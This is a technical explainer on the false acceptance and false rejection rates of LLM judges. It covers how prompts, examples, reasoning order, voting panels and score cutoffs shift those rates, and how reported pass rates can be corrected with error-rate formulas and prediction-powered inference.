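In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) compared system rankings based on GPT-4's labels with rankings based on human labels. On the 2020 collection, the two rankings correlated at 0.90 under one common measure, but 78% of the systems changed position. GPT-4's labels also produced many false discoveries. Of the pairs of systems that didn't differ significantly under human labels, 36–72% did under GPT-4's labels, even with equal numbers of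 queries. People and GPT-4 had labelled different queries, so there would have been some disagreement even if people had labelled both sets, and Otero and colleagues don't measure how much.

In pass/fail marking, a false rejection fails a student who deserved to pass. The choice of judge matters a great deal. On the Brazilian essays described earlier, Sunkavalli found that the strictest and most lenient of 12 judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human marks.

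Recalibrating Nova Lite, one of the strict judges, removed 46 false rejections per 100 essays but added 15 false acceptances. This reduces the expected harm unless a false acceptance is more than about three times as harmful as a false rejection. That might be true for an exam for a safety-critical job, but it wouldn't be for a practice essay.

### MagicSchool's review queue

When people review the faults a judge flags, each false rejection takes some of their time. If one output in 1,000 is defective, and a judge catches every defect and has an FRR of 1%, only about 9% of its flags will be right.

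*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools for schools are used by millions of teachers. Its 21 deployed evaluators are LLM judges that each look for one kind of fault, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a mishandled crisis. Analysts use their flags to find where the products may need changing. The evaluators don't block responses, because a separate system moderates live conversations.

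Over six months, these checks produced 140,000 flags from 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of them. The second model may also have been wrong, so 94% isn't a measured false alarm rate. Once, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent time establishing that the products hadn't become worse.

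The team chose a judge model for each evaluator, rewrote most of the rubrics so that responses would fail only for clear and substantial faults, and ran many of the judges several times on each response. A response now reaches the main queue only if every run fails it. Responses with split verdicts go into a separate, lower-priority record.

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new versions on 2,482 responses to artificial but realistic requests, and on 570 examples of severe failures.

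| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, lowest and highest evaluator | 73% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

With the old queue, analysts would have read about 167 flags to find one real fault, and they would now read about two. The old queue was worth reading only if finding a fault was worth more than the effort of about 167 reviews.

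The improvement is large, but the precision figure calls for caution. Thirty of the 43 correct flags came from two evaluators that look for cut-off or malformed responses. Across the other 19 evaluators, only 13 of 58 flags were correct, or 22%. The team also used the same 2,482 responses to choose the new settings, so precision may be lower on other responses. It audited the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new flags entirely by hand, which may explain some of the rise in confirmed faults.

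The severe examples tested whether the judges had simply become lenient. Each evaluator had between 12 and 79 of them, and people confirmed that every one was an unmistakable failure. An evaluator that caught 12 out of 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The perfect score is also partly due to how the team built the test. They kept only examples that several LLM judges had also marked as failures, and they required the evaluators for the most serious faults to catch all of their examples. They dropped one proposed student-safety rubric because it passed a reply that ignored a student's distress.

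The test shows that the new settings still catch obvious failures, but it doesn't measure the FAR on moderate ones. Requiring every run to agree is most likely to miss moderate failures. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because they consider wasted attention worse than missed failures in this queue, and they say the same rule would be wrong for live moderation.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

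MagicSchool's team made that choice without putting a number on either cost. Often nobody can, but people may be able to answer a simpler question: how many sound outputs would they reject to stop one defective output? The answer is the cost ratio. A tester can then show what each judge would cost over the whole range of answers. For judges A and B at a base rate of 90%, the cost per 1,000 outputs, counted in false rejections, is:

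| C_FA ÷ C_FR | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 275 |
| 3 | 135 | 285 |
| 9 | 315 | 315 |
| 30 | 945 | 420 |

If everyone's estimate of the ratio is below 9, they can agree on judge A without agreeing on the ratio. If the estimates fall on both sides of 9, the choice of judge depends on whose estimate the team accepts, and a single accuracy figure would hide that. The base rate needs a range too, because a rise from 90% to 95% would move the break-even ratio from 9 to 19.

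The report should also state who is affected by each error, since the people choosing the judge may be affected by only one. At MagicSchool, analysts deal with the false alarms, while students and teachers are affected by the faults the judges miss. In content moderation, a false rejection affects the person who wrote the post. In *Safety-Flag*, for example, two of three models flagged a harmless post about coming out to one's parents.

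An average FRR can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't compare error rates between groups of students, and they note that their checks on reading level and writing style might disadvantage people who are still learning English. Where error rates could plausibly differ between groups, each group needs its own FAR and FRR, with enough labelled outputs to measure them.

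## Moving a judge toward the balance a task needs

Once a team knows how many false rejections it would tolerate to prevent one false acceptance, it can try to adjust the judge to match. Some adjustments only make the judge stricter or more lenient, so one error rate falls and the other rises. Others make it better at telling sound outputs from weak ones, so at least one rate falls and neither rises, while a few adjustments have neither effect.

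### More detailed instructions

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared three prompts for checking exam answers against the correct ones. The base prompt stated only the task. The short one added fuller instructions and four examples, and the long one added rules, a step-by-step procedure and ten more examples. Ten models used each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 60 judge designs and 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The published shares and totals imply these counts:

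| Prompt | False acceptances | False rejections | Share of errors that are false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

Compared with the base prompt, the long, more detailed prompt prevented 81 false acceptances but added 150 false rejections. The extra detail mainly made the judge stricter. If half of the answers were correct, its criterion (c) rose from about −0.3 to zero, while its sensitivity (d′) fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5.

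The effect varied by model. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of errors that were false acceptances fell from 71% to 28%, but only because false rejections rose from 9 to 56. The number of false acceptances stayed at 22. Gemini 3.7 Flash did better. Its false acceptances fell from 74 to 61, and its false rejections stayed at 2.

The long prompt also set a stricter standard, under which one critical error made an answer wrong even if the final result looked right. Most of the labels came from agreement among the judges themselves, and two-thirds of the designs used the shorter prompts, so a judge that followed the stricter rule could be outvoted and recorded as making a false rejection. Of the 150 added false rejections, 125 were on answers labelled by this vote. On the 47 answers the researchers labelled by hand, judges given the long prompt made fewer errors overall, with 68 fewer false acceptances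 and 25 more false rejections. There is good evidence that more detailed prompts make judges stricter, but the apparent drop in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones may come from the labels.

Reasoning effort had almost no effect on how strict the judges were or how well they told correct answers from incorrect ones. They made about 431 false acceptances at each setting, and accuracy was 96.5% at the default and 96.4% at the low setting. The judges were shown the correct answer, so they had little to work out. Effort may matter more when a judge has to find the fault itself.

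### Examples in the prompt

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, published in November 2026, tested how example verdicts affect a judge. Llama 3.1 8B checked answers to questions about videos against reference answers, and only the four examples in its prompt changed. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 56.5% of the answers from the first dataset were accepted.

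| Examples (accepted : rejected) | Answers the judge accepted | FAR | FRR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 38% | 27% | 0.9 | −0.16 |
| 2 : 2, first set | 55.5% | 46% | 37% | 0.4 | −0.11 |
| 2 : 2, second set | 55.0% | 38% | 32% | 0.8 | −0.08 |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 76% | 6% | 0.8 | −1.12 |

Examples skewed toward acceptance made the judge far more lenient, with no clear change in how well it told sound answers from weak ones. An equal skew toward rejection didn't make it stricter. The pattern was the same in the second dataset, where the judge accepted 83% of answers with examples skewed toward acceptance and 64% with examples skewed toward rejection, compared with 63.5% in the human labels.

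The paper suggests that examples of rejection first had to overcome the judge's existing lean toward acceptance. Its figures give this little support, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The result also comes from only one small model and one skewed set in each direction, and the acceptance-heavy set had a different mix of question types. A prompt with only rejected examples might still make a judge stricter.

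For now, balancing accepted and rejected examples is a sensible way to remove accidental leniency, but adding rejected examples does not reliably make a judge stricter. Results also depend on which examples are chosen, so the paper recommends averaging over at least four different draws.

### Giving the reason before the verdict

Mahmud's default prompt for reviewing hardware modules put the verdict before a short reason. An alternative prompt put the reason first and added an instruction to trace the signals, operators and timing step by step. Mahmud then tested each change separately on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B, the three models that had gained most from the two combined. The table gives averages over the three models.

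| Prompt | FAR | FRR | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, short reason | 2.6% | 50.3% | 73.5% | 1.9 | +0.98 |
| Verdict first, then tracing | 2.9% | 51.5% | 72.2% | 1.9 | +0.97 |
| Short reason first | 8.8% | 28.1% | 81.4% | 2.0 | +0.43 |
| Tracing first | 8.8% | 17.8% | 86.7% | 2.3 | +0.24 |

Tracing after the verdict roughly tripled the length of the replies but had no useful effect. Putting a short reason first mainly lowered the judge's threshold for accepting an output, which nearly halved the false rejection rate but more than tripled the false acceptance rate. Tracing before the verdict cut false rejections by another ten points with no further rise in false acceptances, which suggests that the judge also got better at telling sound outputs from weak ones. The total gain in d′, which measures that ability, is about as large as its margin of error, so the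 evidence for the lower threshold is stronger.

A model that has already written its verdict can't use later reasoning to change it. In 15 replies to the default prompt, a model gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite. Gemma, for instance, passed a module and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function. When the models gave their reason first, they got all 15 right.

The averages don't show how differently FAR changed between models, which matters if false acceptances are harmful. With tracing first, Gemma's FAR stayed at 3.5%, but GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. Llama 3.3 70B became more lenient but not much more accurate. Its FAR rose from 26% to 36% and its FRR fell from 41% to 29%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

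Having a judge reason before it gives a verdict doesn't always make it more lenient. In the search tests described earlier, asking GPT-4 to explain its verdict made it stricter. One small arithmetic judge became less accurate when it reasoned through faulty solutions. A team should measure the effect on its own task.

### Accounts of how the work was done

Many judges also receive the other model's account of its steps. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether a longer account makes a judge easier to fool. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the customer reviews shown to the judge always revealed the fault. The account ranged from nothing to a detailed list of checks, and the most elaborate version included a false claim that the broken criterion had been verified.

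Longer accounts made the judges stricter. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the pooled FRR rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, while the FAR fell from 1.4% to zero. The pooled c moved from +0.94 to +1.59. Qwen3-Next 80B's FRR rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, but two Claude Opus models changed much less.

Chen and colleagues conclude that discrimination held steady, because the pooled d′ stayed between 2.2 and 2.7. But the judges accepted so few faulty recommendations that this comparison depends on about four false acceptances out of 285. Qwen3-Next's own d′, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 2.2 to 0.7. The model rejected every faulty recommendation in both conditions, but with the elaborate account it also rejected nearly every sound one.

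With the most elaborate account, adding the restaurant's name to each review cut the FRR from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3 27B. The implied d′ for Qwen3-Next rose back to about 2.0, so the names improved discrimination as well as shifting the acceptance threshold. Before the names were added, about 60% of the explanations for false rejections were that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, but none were afterwards.

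Removing an account won't necessarily make a judge more lenient. Every fault in the restaurant test was visible, but judges of computer-use agents may have little evidence beyond the agent's own claim of success, and might become stricter without that claim.

### Panels of judges

A panel changes the error rates through its voting rule. Suppose that *n* judges have the same FAR and FRR and make their errors independently. If the panel accepts an output only when all of them accept it, then:

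panel FAR = FAR^*n*

panel FRR = 1 − (1 − FRR)^*n*

With a majority vote of three, an error rate of *e* becomes 3*e*² − 2*e*³, for both false acceptances and false rejections. The table shows the results of these rules for three judges like lenient judge A (FAR 30%, FRR 5%) and for three like strict judge B (FAR 5%, FRR 30%).

| Rule | Three like A: FAR / FRR | Three like B: FAR / FRR |
|---|---|---|
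| Accept only if all accept | 2.7% / 14.3% | 0.01% / 65.7% |
| Majority vote | 21.6% / 0.7% | 0.7% / 21.6% |
| Reject only if all reject | 65.7% / 0.01% | 14.3% / 2.7% |

If a panel of judges is too lenient, it helps to accept an output only when every judge accepts it. A panel that is too strict can instead accept any output that at least one judge accepts. A majority vote lowers both error rates only if each starts below 50%. For example, three independent judges that each have an FAR of 75% would have a majority FAR of 84%.

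**Shared errors.** Real judges often make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges like A still have an FAR of 30% each, but they all accept the same 20% of defective outputs and err independently on the rest. Requiring all three to accept then gives an FAR of 20.2%, instead of the 2.7% it would be if all their errors were independent, and a majority vote gives 23.4%. Any voting rule that accepts an output when every judge does will have an FAR at least as high as the share of defective outputs that they all accept.

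*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much nine judges overlapped in their errors. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is approximately:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

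Jain and colleagues' panel of 14 judges had the same problem, and their shared errors were mostly acceptances of invalid programming feedback. The judges unanimously accepted 26% of the invalid feedback, compared with the roughly 2% expected if they had erred independently at their typical rates. They unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid feedback, close to the 56% expected from independent errors. Requiring unanimous acceptance would therefore have produced an FRR of about 42%, counting missing labels as rejections, and still left an FAR of 26%.

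Jain and colleagues chose a milder rule, the minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This gave an FAR of 69.1%, compared with 80.8% for a majority vote, and an FRR of 4.5%. The veto would still be a poor filter, since it accepts more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. It also needs labelled data, because the best number of vetoes depends on the panel.

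Their second remedy corrects the estimated quality of a model without changing any verdict. The pass-rate formula given earlier depends on the share of the model's outputs that are sound and on the judge's two error rates. A regression fits these shares and error rates to 196 observed pass rates, from 14 judges each assessing 14 feedback-writing models, while staying close to human labels for some of the models. With five labelled models, its estimate of a sixth model's quality was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. The largest of the veto's six errors was 2.8 points, but comparing that with an average error favours the regression. With no human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. It also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses.

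Other panels gained little from voting. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated samples from the same Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one dataset. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models helped less than it would have if the models' errors were independent.

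In Mahmud's hardware tests, the best trio chosen by cross-validation only matched the best single judge, at 97.4%, but changing the voting rule shifted the balance. When a module failed only if both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it, the FRR was 0.9%, lower than either judge's alone, and the FAR was 3.5%. The only false rejection was the mislabelled module mentioned earlier.

Panels work better when their members are biased in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Averaging the ratings of three judges based on different models cut the average deviation from human ratings by 35–37%. Averaging can't remove a bias that all three share.

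### Setting a cut on scores

Prompts and panels shift a judge's acceptance threshold by amounts that are hard to predict. In Laubrock's tests, adding one sentence about the base rate moved c, the measure of that threshold, by 0.42 on average. Cacioli found that changing the sampling temperature altered measured discrimination as well as the threshold, so temperature doesn't adjust the threshold alone.

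If a judge gives graded scores, a tester can place the bar directly:

1. Score a labelled set that contains both sound and defective outputs.
2. Calculate the FAR and FRR at every possible cut.
3. Choose the cut with the lowest expected cost at the base rate expected in use.
4. Measure both rates again on labelled outputs that played no part in the choice.

Tuning the score threshold changes how many outputs a judge accepts, but it can't improve discrimination because the order of the outputs stays the same. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models that decided from metadata whether to keep each of 1,047 videos, first with a threshold of 0.5 and then with a tuned one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tuned threshold raised the false rejection rate from 6.5% to 39.6%. The published precision figures imply that it lowered the false acceptance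 rate from about 65% to 26%. The F1 score rose by only 0.06, and for two of the four models any gain in F1 could have been due to chance. Whether the new balance is better depends on how harmful it is to discard a good video.

Tuning a judge's threshold helps most when the judge ranks outputs well but the threshold is too high or too low. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector of alignment failures in AI outputs. On four benchmarks, the detector had an AUC of 0.96 but flagged too few failures at a threshold of 0.5. Across 31 benchmarks, fitting the threshold on ten labelled items recovered most of the available gain in F1. The method failed on benchmarks with few examples of one class, such as one with 139 positives and nine negatives.

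Ten labels may be enough to improve the average result, but they can't ensure a good result in any one trial. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a cheap judge to choose between two answers and let GPT-6 decide when the judge's confidence fell below a threshold. Choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy lost more than two percentage points in 40–50% of trials, however many labels were used. Choosing it by the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval reduced the share of such trials to about 5% with 96 labels. Fitting a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks reduced the share to 0.6%.

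A pass mark taken from a human scale is especially unreliable. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), applying a fixed pass mark of 7 to judges' raw scores misstated the share of acceptable outputs by a median of 24 percentage points. Correcting the average score reduced the median error to 11 points. A constant that didn't use the judge's scores reproduced the overall share almost exactly, so matching the human pass rate doesn't show that a judge accepts the right outputs.

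A cutoff is useful only if the scores near it vary. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of Mahmud's 228 modules, so a cutoff on its stated confidence could change only a few verdicts. Mistral Small 3.2 had the same problem because it gave nearly all research proposals the same score.

Confidence scores can also vary without separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. When Qwen3-Next wrongly rejected a sound restaurant recommendation, its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100, compared with 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma 3 27B's averages were further apart, at 75.6 and 91.3, so sending its low-confidence rejections to a person would catch some of the false ones.

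A tester can check for bunching by counting how many labelled outputs change verdict with each step of the cut. If one step takes the FAR from 60% to 5%, no cut gives a balance in between. The model's probabilities for its two verdict words may give a finer score, though these can be bunched too. Another possible score is the number of panel members that accept an output, and the minority veto is a cut on that number.

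A team that can train its own judge has more options. In a study of how models decide whether to act, Dong and colleagues shifted the internal activity of four models toward acting or not acting, then trained each model to imitate its shifted version. This changed the models' threshold for acting with no significant change in discrimination. Training on correct labels improved discrimination but also changed the threshold, so a newly trained judge would need its cutoff reset.

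### An order for trying them

The cheapest changes come first, and the cut comes after every change to the prompt, because a new prompt can shift all the scores.

1. **Correct what the judge sees.** Label each piece of evidence with what it describes, and test the judge with and without the other model's account of its work.
2. **Correct the instructions.** State what makes an output acceptable, remove rules that the labels don't share, and balance the examples.
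3. **Put the reason before the verdict**, particularly if the judge normally gives short answers. Ask it to check the output step by step within that reason.
4. **Set the cut on labelled scores**, if they vary enough.
5. **Try a panel of different models**, with a voting rule that offsets their shared lean. If they miss the same defects, a judge with better discrimination is likely to help more than additional votes.

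The team should measure both error rates on the same labelled outputs after each step and keep the change only if it lowers the expected loss. If d′ is high enough, the team can go straight to the fourth step. If the team tries many versions on one set, it will eventually favour one that did well by luck, so it should test the final choice on labelled outputs that no earlier step used.

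## Correcting reported scores for a biased judge

Adjusting a judge rarely brings both of its error rates to zero, so the reported pass rate usually differs from the true pass rate. A tester who knows the judge's false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) can estimate the true pass rate with a short formula.

### How the errors distort a pass rate

With θ for a system's true pass rate, the pass-rate formula given earlier is:

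reported = θ × (1 − FRR) + (1 − θ) × FAR

Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in November 2025 and at the ICML conference in 2026, use the example of a judge with an FAR of 30% and an FRR of 10%. The formula gives these results for three systems:

| True pass rate | Sound and accepted | Defective but accepted | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
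| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The same judge scores the weak system too high and the strong one too low. It scores the middle system correctly only because its errors cancel, with 7.5 false acceptances and 7.5 false rejections per 100 outputs. The errors cancel when the base rate θ equals FAR ÷ (FAR + FRR). Above that rate, even a lenient judge understates a system's quality.

The judge also shrinks the gap between the weakest and strongest systems from 40 percentage points to 24, because its errors scale every true gap by Youden's J (1 − FAR − FRR), which is 0.6 here.

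Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

corrected = (reported − FAR) ÷ (1 − FAR − FRR)

For the strongest system, this is (0.84 − 0.30) ÷ 0.6, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

### When the denominator is close to zero

If J is zero, the judge accepts sound and defective outputs equally often. It then reports the same rate for every system, so no formula can recover the true rate.

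A small positive J makes the correction unstable. Suppose a judge has an FAR of 50% and an FRR of 40%, so J is 0.1. A reported rate of 55% corrects to 50%, but a reported rate of 56% corrects to 60%. If the FAR were really 52%, the reported 55% would correct to 37.5%.

The formula also gives an impossible, negative rate when chance brings the reported rate below the FAR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether comments from different reviewers were similar. In a labelled sample, the model wrongly judged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) to be similar. The paper therefore sets the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the model judges fewer than 3.2% of pairs to be similar.

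Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of an uninformative correction. Mistral Large judged the reasoning in Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions, with an estimated J of 0.09. The corrected accuracy was 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 100%. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

### A false trend after a judge is replaced

Suppose a team replaces the judge in Lee and colleagues' example with one that has an FAR of 10% and an FRR of 20%. If the system's true pass rate stays at 80%, its reported pass rate falls from 78% to 66%. The new judge makes the system look worse even though it is better at telling sound outputs from defective ones, with a J of 0.7 instead of 0.6. Even if the true pass rate rose to 90%, the reported rate would fall to 73%. The true rate would have to reach 97% for the reported rate to stay at 78%.

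Real changes can be this large. When Li told the same model to score more strictly, the average overall score it gave summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li points out that a team that misdiagnoses a drop in scores might roll back a healthy product or dismiss a real decline as a change in the judge.

Correcting the 66% with the new judge's error rates gives 80%, and the false trend disappears. Correcting it with the old judge's rates gives 60%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Each version therefore needs its own error rates, particularly because measured shifts between versions go in both directions. Scoring the anchor set with the new judge gives the new rates without new human labels.

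### How precise the corrected rate is

A corrected rate has two sources of uncertainty. The system's scored outputs are only a sample, and the tester has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes both. Let *r* be the reported rate and *n* the number of outputs that only the judge has scored. Let *m*_D and *m*_S be the numbers of labelled defective and sound outputs. The 95% margin is approximately:

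margin = 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n* + (1 − θ)² × FAR(1 − FAR) ÷ *m*_D + θ² × FRR(1 − FRR) ÷ *m*_S) ÷ (1 − FAR − FRR)

The first term under the root is the uncertainty from the scored outputs, and the other two come from the error rates. Dividing by J increases all three.

The strongest system's corrected rate is 90%. With 1,000 scored outputs and a labelled set of 100 defective and 100 sound outputs, the margin of error is 9.7 percentage points. An interval around the uncorrected 84% would have a margin of only 2.3 points, but it would exclude the true rate. Scoring an unlimited number of outputs would reduce the corrected rate's margin only to 8.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled set.

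Lee and colleagues' full version adds a few imaginary acceptances and rejections to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. It also shifts the centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%. In this example, the interval runs from 81% to 100%. In their simulations with this judge and these sample sizes, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

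**Dividing the labels.** The tester can narrow the interval by labelling more of whichever class matters more. When both error rates are small, Lee and colleagues' rule is approximately:

*m*_D ÷ *m*_S = (1 ÷ *r* − 1) × √(FAR ÷ FRR)

For the 90% system, the rule assigns about 50 of the 200 labels to defective outputs and 150 to sound ones, and the margin falls from 9.7 points to 8.4. Nearly all of that system's outputs are sound, so an error in the FRR affects more of them. For a system with a true rate of 20%, the rule assigns about 141 labels to defective outputs and 59 to sound ones.

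Because the rule depends on the error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each class before dividing up the remaining labels. Finding defective outputs by labelling only what the judge rejects would miss the defective ones it accepts and make the FAR look too low.

Correction removes the false fall from 78% to 66%, but it doesn't make the trend precise. With 1,000 scored outputs before and after the judge changed, and 100 labelled outputs of each class, the margin of error on the corrected difference is about 14 points if the two judges' errors are independent. Rescoring the old outputs with the new judge reduces the margin to about 6 points if the true rate hasn't changed, because the same error rates then apply to both periods and most of the uncertainty about them cancels.

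### Using the labels directly

If people can label a random sample of the system's own outputs, prediction-powered inference is one better way to use those labels. It measures the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and people's in that sample, then corrects the reported rate by that difference. In 200 random outputs from the 90% system, people would accept about 180 and the judge about 168, so the judge understates the rate by about 6 points. Adding 6 points to its reported 84% gives 90%.

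A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human verdicts poorly. The table compares the options for the 90% system. Every option uses 200 human labels, and those that use the judge also use 1,000 outputs that only the judge has scored.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Error-rate formula, 100 defective and 100 sound outputs | ±9.7 points |
| Error-rate formula, 50 defective and 150 sound outputs | ±8.4 points |
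| Human labels on 200 random outputs, without the judge | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ with the same 200 random outputs | ±3.7 points |

Using the human labels alone would give an estimate more than twice as precise as correcting this judge's score with the error-rate formula. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula does better than labels alone, assuming that the judge scores an unlimited number of outputs. If the two error rates are equal, each must be below about 15% for the formula to do better. If both are 10%, the formula is more precise only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

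Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76–96 percentage points wide with the formula and 27–30 with PPI++. The judges were poor, with estimated J values from 0.14 to 0.46, and the difference would be smaller with better judges.

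An important advantage of the error-rate formula is that the labelled set can have a different base rate from the system's outputs. Suppose half of the labelled outputs are sound. The judge in the example accepts 60% of the labelled set, overstating the true rate by 10 points. Subtracting 10 points from the 84% reported for the 90% system would give 74%, whereas the formula gives the correct 90%. A balanced labelled set therefore suits the formula, while a random sample of the system's outputs suits PPI++.

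### When only bounds on the error rates are available

A team may have few labels but some idea of how often the judge errs, perhaps from a related task. If the FAR is between 20% and 40%, the FRR is between 5% and 15%, and the reported rate is 84%, the correction formula gives a true rate between 80% and 98%.

In April 2026, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, combined such bounds with a small labelled sample. Their method considers possible values of θ, the FAR and the FRR, and calculates how probable each observation would be:

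| Observation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Labelled sound, judge accepts | θ × (1 − FRR) |
| Labelled sound, judge rejects | θ × FRR |
| Labelled defective, judge accepts | (1 − θ) × FAR |
| Labelled defective, judge rejects | (1 − θ) × (1 − FAR) |
| No label, judge accepts | θ × (1 − FRR) + (1 − θ) × FAR |
| No label, judge rejects | 1 minus the line above |

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all outputs. The method starts from the error rates in the labelled sample and adjusts all three values in small steps to raise the likelihood. If a step takes an error rate outside its bounds, the method resets that rate to the nearest bound. The labelled sample must be random, because its share of sound outputs also helps determine θ.

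Without bounds, the method performed about as well as PPI++, but its estimates varied much less when it used bounds that contained the true error rates. Forcing the PPI++ estimate into the range the bounds allow didn't work as well.

Shen and colleagues also tested bounds on the judge's error rates taken from another dataset. Llama 3.1 8B checked a small model's classifications of toxic comments, with 50 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from the judge alone. Its FAR was 6.1% and its FRR 5.3%, compared with 5.2% and 6.3% on a similar dataset of offensive posts. Bounds centred on the rates from the offensive posts gave more accurate estimates than the other practical methods compared. The transfer was easy because both datasets used the same two models and the error rates differed by only about one percentage point.

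In simulations, the method was sometimes less accurate than PPI++ when its bounds were narrow and far from the true error rates. Wider bounds reduced this problem but made the estimates somewhat less precise. Wide bounds are safer when a team is unsure where its bounds came from.

### When error rates differ between systems

The correction formula assumes that the judge's error rates on the labelled set also hold for the system under test. They may not if that system's outputs differ in style or difficulty from those in the labelled set.

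Suppose that two systems each produce sound outputs 80% of the time, and that the judge accepts 30% of the unsound outputs from both. It rejects 10% of the first system's sound outputs but 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second's are terse. The reported rates are then 78% and 70%. If the tester corrects both using the judge's error rates on the first system, they become 80% and 67%, and the false gap grows from 8 points to 13.

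Correcting two systems' scores with the same pair of error rates divides the reported gap between them by J. This makes the gap bigger but never changes which system is ahead, so it can't fix a ranking the judge got wrong.

Fiedler found a severe case with the biology questions, where Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma 3 12B's right answers and only 1% of Qwen 2.5 7B's, even though Gemma was right more often.

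| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's uncorrected score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

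Correcting with Qwen's error rates made a wrong result much worse. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. Part of the problem may be the labels, which recorded whether the final answer was right. The judge received only the reasoning and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient, so it could properly reject weak reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25% of Gemma 3's right answers, which suggests that something about those answers led to the rejections.

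Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with its interval. On biology, J was clearly lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, so a tester would have seen a reason not to share error rates between them. On mathematics, the difference in J could have been chance, but the shared correction still put Qwen 8.9 points ahead (95% interval 3.0 to 15.6) when the models were practically tied. A difference that isn't statistically significant is therefore poor evidence that sharing error rates is safe.

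The correction can also overestimate a new system's pass rate if its mistakes are subtler than the labelled ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of the labelled defective outputs but 60% of the new system's defective outputs, with an FRR of 10% on both. If the new system's true pass rate is 80%, the reported pass rate is 84%, and the correction raises it to 90%. Such changes in FAR can be large, as in the earlier example where it rose from 32% to 83% as answer-writing models improved.

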